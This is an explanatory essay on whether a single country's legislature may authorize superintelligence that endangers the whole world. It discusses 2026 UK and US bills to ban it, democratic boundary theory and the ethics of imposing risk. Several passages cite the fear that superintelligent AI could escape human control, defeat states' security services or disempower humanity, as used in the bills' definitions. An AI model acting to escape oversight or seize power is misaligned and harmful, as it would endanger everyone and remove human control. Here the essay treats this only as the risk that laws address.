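# Can one country's legislature authorize a technology that puts the whole world at risk?

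## What would a national vote decide, and for whom?

A national legislature makes law for one country and answers only to that country's voters. This is rarely a problem, because most laws, such as speed limits and tax rates, mainly affect the people whose representatives voted for them. But some technologies can also endanger people the legislature does not represent. An engineered pathogen that escaped from one laboratory could kill people on every continent, including people whose governments did not know the laboratory existed. Such a danger is a global risk, meaning a chance of serious harm to people in all or nearly all countries, whichever country creates it.

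The present case is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Opponents argue, as the British MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons in September 2026, that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". If they are right, the effects of a failure in California would spread beyond California. A legislature that voted to let such a project go ahead would be authorizing it. An authorization is a formal decision by a public body to permit an activity that would otherwise be forbidden or unregulated.

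### Valid, lawful, legitimate

A simpler case is a parliament that votes to license a nuclear reactor two kilometres from its border. Lawyers at home will ask whether the licence is legally valid, meaning that the right body granted it by the procedure the constitution requires. The neighbouring government will ask whether the licence breaches the country's duties to other states under a treaty or general international law. A farmer across the border, who has no vote in that parliament, may ask what right its members had to decide how much danger she should live with. Her question is about legitimacy, the moral right of a body to make a decision for certain people.

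These questions can have different answers. A licence can be valid under domestic law and still violate a neighbouring state's legal rights. Where no rule of international law applies, the licence can be both valid and lawful, yet the farmer's complaint is just as strong. Whether the reactor is a sensible project is a separate question, because a body with every right to decide can decide badly. A vote by the people's representatives settles only whether the licence is valid under domestic law.

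The Statement on Superintelligence is the best-known call for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published it in October 2025, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify which public must agree. If it means the public in the developer's own country, American opinion could lift the ban for the whole world. If it means the public of each country separately, a single unwilling electorate could keep the ban in place permanently. It could also mean humanity as one electorate, though no institution exists to count its votes. A text written to gather signatures can reasonably leave this vague, but anyone drafting a statute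 from it would have to choose whose agreement to require.

### The bills in London and Washington

In September 2026, legislators in two countries proposed statutes of this kind. Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government about ten minutes to argue for a bill of their own (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill with a parliamentary lawyer, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* page presents a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

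The bill is unlikely to become law. The government declined to back it on the day it was introduced, but left room for narrower national security measures, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to pursue an international agreement.

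The second reading, at which MPs debate the principle of a bill, was scheduled for 13 November but probably never took place. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes the debate that Lake, another MP, was due to lead on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That would be an odd description if the House had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier.

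ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to intentionally or recklessly work to develop a superintelligent system in the UK, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Intending the work to produce benefits would not be a defence. Whom the law is for depends more on its definition of superintelligence than on its penalties. Under clause 3, a system is superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to the UK's security by defeating or getting round the country's armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Harm to anyone else is not part of the test. Clause 38 limits the offences to activities in the UK and exempts work that a developer does wholly abroad.

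Sobel presented the bill the same way. He told the Commons that superintelligence built inside the UK's borders "would put our security in jeopardy" and that a truly sovereign country could not allow it. In an article for the website PoliticsHome, he described it as a global threat as well as a national one.

The draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and measures to draw in states that stay outside. They would also have to keep plans ready in case somebody abroad builds a superintelligent system. That second duty makes sense only if a system built in one country can endanger another, which would be as true of a project in Leeds as of one in Nevada. Yet the draft lets the minister decide whether to share the government's findings on the risk with foreign governments.

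The American proposal is broader. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) identified Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two alternative tests for superintelligence. One covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. American foreign policy would use agreements and export controls to try to prevent superintelligence anywhere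 in the world.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI systems short of superintelligence until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and obtain the department's final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The proposal therefore combines a ban with a system of authorization run by a purely American body. It had no bill number when Casar and Sanders unveiled it on 23 September, and its chances look poor. That same week, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

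The bill's two sponsors described its purpose differently. In the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar warned of a risk to "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". Sanders included people outside the United States: "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." The summary does not specify how people in other countries would do so, other than through their governments signing an agreement with Washington.

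### What lifting a ban would permit

Both bills would ban the technology. The harder case is a vote some years later to lift one of the bans, perhaps for a single project that experts have judged safe enough. ControlAI's draft has no clause on lifting the ban and doesn't need one, because Parliament can repeal any Act by an ordinary majority. The American proposal calls its ban "permanent", but that can only mean the ban has no expiry date, since a later Congress could repeal it with another statute.

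If Parliament repealed Sobel's ban, it would remove certain crimes from United Kingdom law. The repeal would have little legal effect abroad. Nobody in Brazil, for example, would gain a permission or lose a right under Brazilian law. But a developer in Britain could then run a project whose failure might kill people in Brazil.

This is why permitting the technology is different from prohibiting it. A parliament that lets its own companies endanger foreigners is imposing a risk on them, but it hardly needs their consent to stop those companies. Foreigners may lose something from a prohibition, since a superintelligence that worked might cure their diseases too, but it would be a stretch to claim that Britain owed it to them to build one.

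Repealing a ban on superintelligence seems to need more authority than never having passed one, even though repeal would only restore the UK's current position. A company needs no British licence to attempt superintelligence today, and the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI. But a legislature that has never considered the matter has not decided anything. One that banned superintelligence because it might overpower the state, and then lifts the ban, has accepted the remaining risk on behalf of everyone who bears it. This distinction has limits, because a legislature that understands the danger and never holds a vote exposes people abroad to just as much of it. Whatever is wrong with repeal is probably wrong with knowing inaction as well, although a vote makes it easier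 to see who decided.

The sponsors' wider aim is a worldwide treaty against superintelligence. If one were in force, a member country that simply repealed its own ban would be breaking a promise to the other parties, even if the vote at home was entirely proper. Without such a treaty, it is far less clear what international law requires.

### Who bears the risk

Suppose Congress lifts the ban for one project in the United States, and the project carries a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth. The 1% is an illustrative figure that makes the arithmetic easy, not an estimate of the danger from any real project.

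The United Nations estimated the world's population in 2025 at about 8.23 billion, including some 347 million people in the United States. Expected deaths are the number of people at risk multiplied by the probability of the disaster. For this project, that is about 82 million deaths, of which around 3.5 million would be in the United States and the other 79 million or so, or 96%, would be abroad. If the same project were in the United Kingdom, which has just under 70 million people, more than 99% of the expected deaths would be abroad.

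| Country that votes | Share of humanity | Expected deaths at home | Expected deaths abroad | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 3.5 million | 78.8 million | 96% |
| United Kingdom | 0.8% | 0.7 million | 81.6 million | 99% |
| India | 17.8% | 14.6 million | 67.7 million | 82% |

India is there because it has the largest population of any country. Even its parliament would be deciding mostly for other people.

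Readers who think 1% is too high or too low can use their own figure, and the last column will stay the same. If *N* is the world's population, *n* the population of the country that votes and *p* the probability of disaster, expected deaths abroad are *p*(*N* − *n*) out of a total of *pN*. The probability cancels, so the share abroad is 1 − *n*/*N*. At one chance in a million, expected deaths from the American project would be about 8,200, still with 96% of them outside the United States. The share would change only if the death rate in the voting country differed from the rate elsewhere.

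The figure of 82 million expected deaths is an average of two possible outcomes, a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. A voter in Ohio and a shopkeeper in Lagos each face a 1% chance of being killed, but only the voter has a representative in the legislature that makes the decision.

By these figures, a legislature could also go wrong while serving its own voters faithfully. If Congress counts only Americans and expects the project to save five million of them through better medicine, that benefit outweighs the 3.5 million expected American deaths. If everybody's deaths count, the project has to save more than 82 million lives to offset them. Foreigners would presumably get some of the medicine too, so the real gap may be smaller. But a legislature that counts only its own people has no reason to find out how much smaller, and the fewer people it represents, the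 fewer lives a project has to save to seem worthwhile.

### The argument in four steps

These numbers don't prove that Congress lacks the right to decide. Countries with small populations often make decisions that affect countries with large ones. A conclusion about legitimacy requires a further argument, which follows.

1. A legislature's authority comes from the people it represents.
2. The technology exposes other people to grave risk.
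3. Exposing people to grave risk requires authority that extends to them.
4. So one legislature's vote is not enough.

The opening premise sounds like a truism of democratic theory, but the argument depends on a strong version of it, in which a legislature's authority comes *only* from the people it represents. If authority could also come from another source, such as the quality of the legislature's judgment or its being the only body able to act in time, then its vote might legitimately bind or expose outsiders who never elected it. Defenders of national decision could challenge the premise on these grounds.

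The claim that AI poses a grave risk is partly factual. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or easy to control, will reject it but can accept the rest of the argument, which would then apply only to a technology that did pose such a risk. Supporters of the two bills cannot consistently reject the claim, since they want a ban because they believe the danger is grave. A future majority for repeal would have to explain what had changed.

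The argument depends mostly on the premise that grave risk requires authority extending to the people who bear it. Read loosely, this premise forbids far too much. Governments license airlines whose planes cross other countries and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and hardly anyone thinks each licence needs the consent of everyone it might conceivably harm. The word "grave" therefore has to mark a threshold of probability, severity or both. A further question is why exposure to a risk should give people any claim on the decision. One answer is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Another needs no theory of democracy and starts from what people may do to one another without permission.

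The conclusion is only that a national legislature's approval is not enough. That approval may still be necessary, so a project in Nevada might need permission from both Congress and someone else. The four steps don't establish who else would have to approve, such as other legislatures or an international body of the kind envisaged in some 2026 calls for oversight. They also leave open the possibility that no existing body has the authority, in which case nobody could legitimately give permission.

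## Do people abroad have a claim to a say?

The four-step argument rests on the claim that a body may expose people to grave risk only if its authority extends to them. Democracies usually get their authority by letting people vote. But someone must first decide who may vote, and democratic theorists have trouble explaining who should be included.

### The boundary problem

When Scotland held a referendum on independence in 2014, only residents of Scotland could vote. Someone in Cardiff might have objected that everyone in the United Kingdom should have a vote on breaking it up. An earlier referendum on who should vote would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides would have disagreed about who should vote in that one too.

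Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan wrote in 1983 that democracy could not solve it. Arrhenius quotes his reasoning in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that democracy is a method for making group decisions, so the group must exist before anyone can use the method.

In practice, wars, treaties and royal marriages drew most national borders, and the adult citizens inside them vote. In a paper for Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that this arrangement once had a respectable justification. When people mostly dealt with their neighbours, an electorate of neighbours included most of those with a stake in its decisions. Now that people regularly affect others far away, living nearby is a poor guide to who has a stake.

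### Everyone a decision affects

The all-affected principle gives people a say in a decision if they have a stake in it, regardless of nearness. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. They credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle anyone would find, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections, and Dahl could not dismiss the idea.

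The all-affected principle could cover the people a decision actually affects, those it probably affects, or those it possibly affects. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, list this choice among the questions that any complete version of the principle has to answer. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that only the broadest reading, which covers everyone possibly affected, is consistent.

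If only people "actually affected" by a decision have a right to vote on it, nobody can draw up the electorate without knowing the result, which itself depends on who votes. In the case of the reactor two kilometres from the border, the farmer had no right to vote if the parliament refuses the licence, because her life goes on as before. But if it grants the licence and the reactor leaks, she should have had a vote.

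Limiting the vote to people who would probably be affected has a similar problem, because which result is probable also depends on who votes. Even without that problem, the rule would exclude the farmer, since a serious accident is unlikely.

The remaining option is to include everyone whom the decision might affect. Goodin applied this test to every option voters could choose and every item they could put on the agenda. A parliament that meets to discuss parking, for example, could vote for a war instead. Almost anyone might be affected by at least one of these possible decisions, so the principle, applied consistently, gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

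Goodin accepted this conclusion, but others think it shows that the argument has gone wrong. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, rejects both the "actual" and the "possible" versions of the principle. He would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. This excludes far-fetched possibilities but would still include people in Brazil if Congress could license a project with a known chance of killing them. It may not narrow the American electorate much, though, because a state with nuclear weapons can foreseeably affect people almost anywhere.

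### Everyone a state coerces

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, the view that only those whom a decision binds or coerces are owed a say in it. This principle seems at first to suit national parliaments, because a country's laws mostly bind the people who live there.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argued that even this narrower principle applies to foreigners. He reasons that democratic theory requires a state to justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, through guards, detention and deportation. The state therefore owes foreigners a justification for its border policy, and must actually give it in institutions where foreigners can take part. Hardly any such institutions exist, so he concludes that present border regimes fall short of democratic legitimacy.

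The political theorist David Miller replied that immigration controls are not coercive, because stopping people from doing one thing is different from forcing them to do another. Abizadeh defended his own position in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). Both men were arguing about people whom a state deliberately keeps out, but a state that endangers foreigners may not want to influence what they do.

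Whether it still subjects them to its power depends on what coercion is. For Abizadeh, a state coerces people by using force to remove some of their options, or by threatening to punish them for choosing an option it forbids. The reactor licence does neither to the farmer. It doesn't order her to do anything, and if the reactor kills her, it won't be because anyone was trying to control her.

There are two ways to argue that the state still subjects the farmer. The first draws on Abizadeh, who objects to coercion because it puts one person under another's will. He therefore treats options removed by deliberate agents differently from options lost in an unpreventable natural disaster. Officials chose to create the farmer's danger, and how safely she lives depends on what they choose next. That is a kind of power over her, but calling it "coercion" stretches the word to cover almost any serious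 effect that somebody could have prevented, which leaves little difference between the two principles.

The other argument is that people abroad should have a say because the law could be enforced against them. If Congress licensed a superintelligence project, American police and soldiers would protect it from anyone who tried to shut it down, including foreigners. That threat of force would be real, but foreigners already face one if they break into any building in Nevada, so this argument would also give everyone abroad a say over American property law.

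Without one of these extensions, the all-subjected principle oddly gives a traveller turned away at a US airport a claim to help make US border policy, but gives no claim to a person abroad whom the United States exposes to a risk of death. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, objects that the principle leaves out many of the forces that now shape people's lives. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle needs the all-affected principle as a supplement and is best treated as part of it.

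### Three test cases

A central bank's decisions, like the reactor, can harm people abroad. When the US Federal Reserve raises its interest rate, a Turkish company with debts in dollars may have to pay more and lay off workers. These effects are common but usually much milder than a nuclear accident. The table compares both cases with a technology that has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

| Who abroad would have a claim? | Reactor near the border | Central bank's interest rate | Technology that could kill everyone |
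|---|---|---|---|
| People actually affected | Nobody, unless there is an accident | Borrowers and workers in many countries | Everyone, if disaster strikes |
| People probably affected | Nobody, if an accident is unlikely | Many of the same borrowers and workers | Nobody, if only the 1% danger counts |
| People possibly affected | Anyone the fallout could reach | Nearly everyone | Everyone |
| People coerced | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

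None of these results is very satisfactory. Most people would probably give the farmer a stronger claim than the Turkish company, but the "probably affected" version does the opposite, because it counts a likely small loss and ignores an unlikely fatal one. The "possibly affected" version includes the farmer but gives her no stronger claim than someone a thousand kilometres downwind. The all-subjected principle gives people abroad no say over interest rates, as most people would expect, but it also gives them no say over a danger to every human life.

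The results for the dangerous technology also depend on treating harm as the only effect that matters. If exposing people to a risk also counts as affecting them, then everyone is actually affected as soon as the project starts. Whether it counts is a question about the ethics of risk and can't be settled by a theory of voting.

### Can the principle be made workable?

Karlsson Schaffer (2012), in *The boundaries of transnational democracy*, argues that the all-affected principle cannot determine who should belong to a democratic community. Deciding whom a decision affects requires a theory of people's interests, and such theories are themselves politically disputed. The principle is also circular. Drawing up an electorate is a decision that affects the people it leaves out, so they should apparently have had a vote on it too. Finally, the principle is impractical. Different decisions affect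 different people, so a country would need a new electorate for every issue, unless it could somehow keep the effects of its decisions at home and spread them equally among its citizens.

Defenders have answered the charge of vagueness by limiting which interests count. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated why some limit is necessary with the example of a woman whom several men want to marry. Her choice affects them all, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Warren replies that people are entitled to be included in a decision only if it affects their essential interests, meaning their ability to develop and direct their own lives. Giving the suitors a vote would violate the woman's essential interests.

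Carol Gould, in her chapter of Fung and Gray's *Taming Economic Power* (2024), argues that people should have input into a decision when it could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. The farmer would qualify because the reactor threatens her life. The Turkish company would not, although workers might if a debt crisis left them unable to feed their families. Karlsson Schaffer had earlier objected to standards of this kind because people disagree about what human rights require, and because a chance to participate would hardly make up for violating them.

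Another reply replaces the yes-or-no test with a scale. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it.

Suppose 50,000 people live close to the reactor on each side of the border, and another 10 million people in the licensing country would get slightly cheaper electricity. If each person near the reactor has a stake of 100 and each of the others has a stake of 1, the foreigners are about 0.5% of the people affected but hold 5 million of the 20 million units of stake, or 25% of the decision-making power. They could not block the reactor by themselves, but the parliament could no longer ignore them.

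The figure of 100 was an assumption, and in a real dispute both governments would argue over it. Proportional influence also conflicts with the idea that citizens are political equals. Dahl wondered whether, under that principle, people who pay more tax should have more votes on taxation. But some institutions already approximate proportional influence. Fung and Gray mention parent-teacher associations, which are open to the parents at a school and not to everyone in the neighbourhood. They also cite Dahl's count of 1,467 separate political bodies in the New York metropolitan region. Overlapping electorates are evidently manageable, at least where they are permanent and a higher authority can settle disputes between them.

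### When the affected group is everyone

Much of this difficulty comes from having to work out whom a decision affects. That isn't necessary for a technology that could kill everyone, because the decision affects everyone.

The vagueness of "affected" matters far less when a technology puts everyone's life at risk. Philosophers disagree about whether a spoiled view or a lower wage harms an essential interest, but every plausible list of such interests includes staying alive. Everyone in the world therefore meets both Gould's threshold and Warren's.

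A decision on superintelligence also avoids part of the circularity. For the reactor, the list of people affected changed with the result of the vote, but here the constituency is the same either way, because the decision determines whether everyone is exposed to the danger. The same electorate could also decide on later projects of this kind. Gould thinks a worldwide electorate would be a mistake for most issues, but allows that Goodin's approach might suit truly global concerns such as climate change.

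Even the dispute over proportional influence matters much less if each person stands to lose one life. All the stakes are then about equal, and influence in proportion to stakes becomes one person, one vote. On the population figures used earlier, Americans would have about 4.2% of the power. They might have more to gain than other people, since the companies and many of the jobs would be American. But if each American's stake were twice anyone else's, their share would rise only to about 8%. Americans would have half the power only if each had a stake about 23 times as large as a foreigner's.

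Some circularity remains, because somebody has to decide whether a project really does endanger the whole world. An American senator who believes that superintelligence is easy to control will say that its effects abroad are no different from those of any other successful product, and that Congress can handle it alone. A worldwide vote to settle the disagreement would already assume that the danger is worldwide. The all-affected principle identifies the electorate only after people agree on the facts, and they do not agree on the facts about superintelligence.

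A decision that risks extinction also concerns people who have not been born and might never be. In Bowman's volume, Gustaf Arrhenius explores the idea of "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people, but someone would have to decide who casts those votes.

A worldwide electorate would also create problems. Gould points out that each person's influence among billions would be minuscule. In a chapter that Fung and Gray summarize, the political philosopher Anna Stilz argues that people in a global electorate might lack the information and media they would need to use their voice well, and that minorities might lack the votes to protect themselves. A global majority could accept a risk of extinction on behalf of a minority that had refused it. These problems are strong reasons to doubt that a world referendum would be a good procedure, but much weaker reasons to think that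 4.2% of the affected people may decide for the rest.

### A right to vote and a right to be counted

A person can have a claim on a decision without having a vote on it. Gould describes a range of options, the weakest being that decision-makers consider the effects on outsiders in their own deliberations. They could also hear from outsiders directly, or give them rights of participation that are either proportional to how much the decision affects them or fully equal. A parliament could start considering the effects on outsiders immediately, but equal participation would require new institutions or seats for foreigners in existing ones.

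Some critics of the all-affected principle accept the weaker claim. The political philosopher Laura Valentini, again in Fung and Gray's summary, thinks decision-makers should take affected interests into account almost everywhere, but denies that being affected entitles a person to a share in the decision. She lived in Britain as a non-citizen during the Brexit referendum, and believes she deserved a say because she contributed to the country's shared institutions. The effect on her life was not enough by itself. A shopkeeper in Lagos who has never dealt with the United States would have no such claim against Congress, though Congress should still take the danger to her into account.

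On Abizadeh's account of legitimacy, this weaker claim leaves out participation. He distinguishes a liberal test, under which a policy must be justifiable to everyone as free and equal people, from a democratic one, under which those people must actually take part. An enlightened autocrat could pass the liberal test by considering everyone's interests fairly, but his subjects would still not be governing themselves. Likewise, a legislature could pass the liberal test by carefully weighing foreign lives, but foreigners would still have no part in the decision.

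The Israeli international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti gives the best-known defence of a duty to weigh foreign interests. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he argues that governments are trustees for humanity at large as well as for their own citizens. He compares a sovereign state to a small apartment in a crowded building, where what one owner does at home can easily harm the family next door. Lawyers used to picture it as a large estate, separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. In a 2011 version of the argument, he wrote that states should consider the effects of their policies abroad even where no treaty requires it.

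This would give foreigners a voice and leave the decision with the state. Benvenisti knew that colonial powers had used the language of trusteeship to justify ruling other peoples. In his summary for Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), he said his version gives no state a licence to intervene in another's affairs, but gives foreigners a chance to speak in the state's own decision-making.

The International Court of Justice later used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026) argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. The support is limited, because the court was writing about what people owe to later generations, and a duty to one's descendants does not obviously extend to living foreigners.

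### An American duty to look abroad

The United States has had a modest rule of this kind since 4 January 1979, when President Jimmy Carter signed Executive Order 12114. The order requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects their major actions would have outside the country, and to consider those effects before approving the actions (National Archives, *Executive Order 12114*, 1979). If an action would harm an area outside every country's jurisdiction, such as the oceans or Antarctica, the agency must prepare a full environmental impact statement. If it would harm a foreign country that has no part in the project, the agency can do a less thorough review, either a joint study with other countries or a concise review of its own.

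The order exempts many of the most dangerous activities. Agencies need not study harm to another country from actions by the president, actions that the president or a cabinet officer directs when national security or the national interest is involved, or most nuclear activities. A licence for an American reactor two kilometres from the Mexican border would be exempt, although supplying the same reactor to Mexico would not. The order also creates no right to sue, so a Mexican farmer could not use it to take an agency to court for ignoring her, and it does not require the agency to ask for her opinion.

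The order still appears to be in force, though the rules around it have weakened. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a different Carter order, from 1977, that had led to government-wide regulations on environmental review. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality then rescinded those regulations, as its chairman explained in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025). Order 12114 has a separate legal basis, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulation for carrying it out, eCFR's *§ 6.400 Purpose and policy*, had not been repealed as of June 2026. But the Council has withdrawn its 1979 guidance on effects abroad. On 25 June the EPA proposed new procedures for domestic reviews and for assessing effects abroad, and in July the attorneys general of 13 states and the District of Columbia opposed them. According to the Sabin Center for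 Climate Change Law's *EPA Narrows NEPA Analysis for Climate Impacts*, under the proposal reviews should generally not consider effects that are "geographically remote".

Even in full force, the order would do little about superintelligence. It applies to federal agencies, so it would not cover a vote in Congress. The new department that Sanders and Casar propose would be an agency, but the order covers only harm to the "natural and physical environment", which might not include a danger to human life from AI. The president could also avoid the order by directing the approval on national security grounds.

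Congress could write a much stronger duty to count foreign deaths equally with American ones. But it would still choose which estimate of the danger to believe. If it settled on a risk of one in a million, people abroad who thought the true figure was 1% could not vote its members out.

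## Is it wrong to expose people to a risk they have not accepted?

The claim that imposing a grave risk on people requires authority over them doesn't have to rest on a theory of voting. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, but he has still wronged her, even if the members of his club had voted to let him do it. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. It is hard to explain why he wronged her without also condemning the driver who passes her on the way home, since the driver exposes her to a chance of death too.

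### Crossing a boundary and paying for it

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictured each person's rights as a boundary around her. Other people may cross it with her permission, as a surgeon does. Nozick asked whether they may sometimes cross it without permission and compensate her afterwards. Full compensation, in his sense, leaves her no worse off than if nobody had crossed it.

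Nozick thought it would be unfair to let people do anything to others as long as they paid compensation afterwards. If a company would give $1 million for permission to do something to you, and you would have accepted $100,000, bargaining would set a price somewhere in between. If the company can act without asking and pay you $100,000 afterwards, it keeps the whole gain. The rule would also frighten people. Someone who hears that a neighbour received $2,000 for a broken arm might think him lucky, but if a stranger announces that he may break your arm next month and pay you $2,000, you will spend the month afraid. Many people whose arms he never breaks will be afraid too, and nobody will compensate them for it. Some injuries are also too serious for any payment to make up for.

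Nozick allowed some boundary crossings without prior consent, when nobody can reach the person or knows who the victim will be, and the act is valuable enough to be worth doing anyway. He admitted he had no precise principle for picking out these cases. For risky acts he listed three policies: forbid the act, allow it if the actor compensates whoever gets hurt, or allow it if the actor pays everyone who faces the risk, hurt or not.

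If a technology could kill everyone, a promise to compensate its victims is worthless, because after the disaster there would be no claimants, heirs or courts, and no company to sue. Nozick saw a smaller version of this problem in ordinary deaths, and suggested that a person could sell the right to collect compensation for her own death and spend the money while she was alive. But the buyer has to expect to outlive her, and nobody would pay for a right to collect money after everyone, including the buyer, is dead.

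Paying everyone in advance at least makes sense. Suppose, for illustration, that people would accept an average of $10,000 each to face a 1% chance of death. Paying 8.23 billion people would then take about $82 trillion. The world produces about $100 trillion a year, according to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building superintelligence, written by a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Many people would refuse the $10,000, especially on behalf of their children.

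### The paralysis problem

Even if compensation can't make the risk acceptable, a ban on imposing risks without consent would fail, as the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). If your right not to be killed included a right that nobody do anything that raises your chance of death at all, nobody would be allowed to drive in your town without your consent. Everyone else in town would have the same right, so each resident could veto everybody else's driving, producing what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

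In their survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Imposition*, Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis. The problem is worse now than it used to be. Oberdiek (2017) points out in *Imposing Risk* that our farming ancestors did not live among cars, mass-produced chemicals and vast construction projects. Everyday actions also have large consequences in the distant future that nobody can foresee, and Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The paralysis argument* that the usual moral rules against doing harm would therefore require people to do as little as possible.

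One answer is that a risk wrongs people only if it leads to harm. On this view, the woman facing the revolver has no complaint, because she is uninjured. In an earlier article, Oberdiek argued that risk takes something from people even when no harm follows, because it leaves them with fewer safe options. Someone who lays traps where you might walk has limited your choices even if you never step on one. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, thought this did not adequately explain how a risk could reduce the autonomy of someone who never learns of it.

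Oberdiek's argument is stronger for a global risk than for traps. A walker who hears about the traps can take another path, but a shopkeeper in Lagos who hears about a dangerous project in Nevada has nowhere safer to go. If Oberdiek is right, the project affects her from the day it starts, and the all-affected principle gives her a claim to a say in the decision even if nothing goes wrong.

### A project with unequal benefits

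If exposing people to a risk can wrong them, but driving is still permissible, we need a way to separate permissible risks from impermissible ones. Philosophers have proposed several, which are easier to compare using a single case. Suppose a superintelligence project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise produce very good medicine, most of which will go to a billion people in richer countries. The figures are invented, and the benefits already account for the chance of disaster.

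| Who | People | Added chance of being killed | Fall in chance of early death from disease | Net effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 1 billion | 1 point | 10 points | 9 points better |
| Everyone else | 7.23 billion | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.5 points worse |

The medicine would save about 136 million people, compared with 82 million expected deaths. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that professional risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a bad event by a measure of how bad it is. By that method, the project is a good one. But 88% of humanity would have a better chance of surviving if nobody built it.

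Hansson gives a smaller example of the problem with relying on totals. Suppose you must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the totals favour putting all the risk on one person. Many people would choose to spread it instead. The totals don't show who bears the risk or, in the superintelligence case, that the people who bear most of it get little of the medicine.

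### Setting a threshold

The simplest way to avoid paralysis is to allow risks below some probability, with a lower limit for worse harms. Nozick considered this but could not see how to set the limit. In the natural rights tradition he was defending, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum size for a harm that is certain. A minimum for harms that are only possible would then look arbitrary. He also noticed that many acts, each with a risk too small to worry anyone, can add up to a serious danger.

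Driving makes it less obvious that the project's 1% risk is over the limit. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly one resident in 8,700. Over a lifetime that comes to nearly 1%, and Americans still drive. But the lifetime figure adds up eighty years of driving by millions of people, including the victims themselves. No ordinary driver exposes any particular stranger to close to a 1% chance of death. If the limit applies to the risk that one decision imposes on one person, it can permit driving and still rule out the project.

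A limit of this kind fails for a different reason if the project's risk is one in a million. That risk is small for each person, so a test applied to each person separately would probably allow it, even though everyone would die at once. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes instead that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm too great for anyone to realistically repair. After a reactor accident, survivors can resettle the area or at least care for the sick, but after extinction nobody would be left to repair anything. This gives a reason to treat extinction as special. However, road deaths are also irreparable, so the rule needs some further limit to avoid forbidding ordinary activities such as driving.

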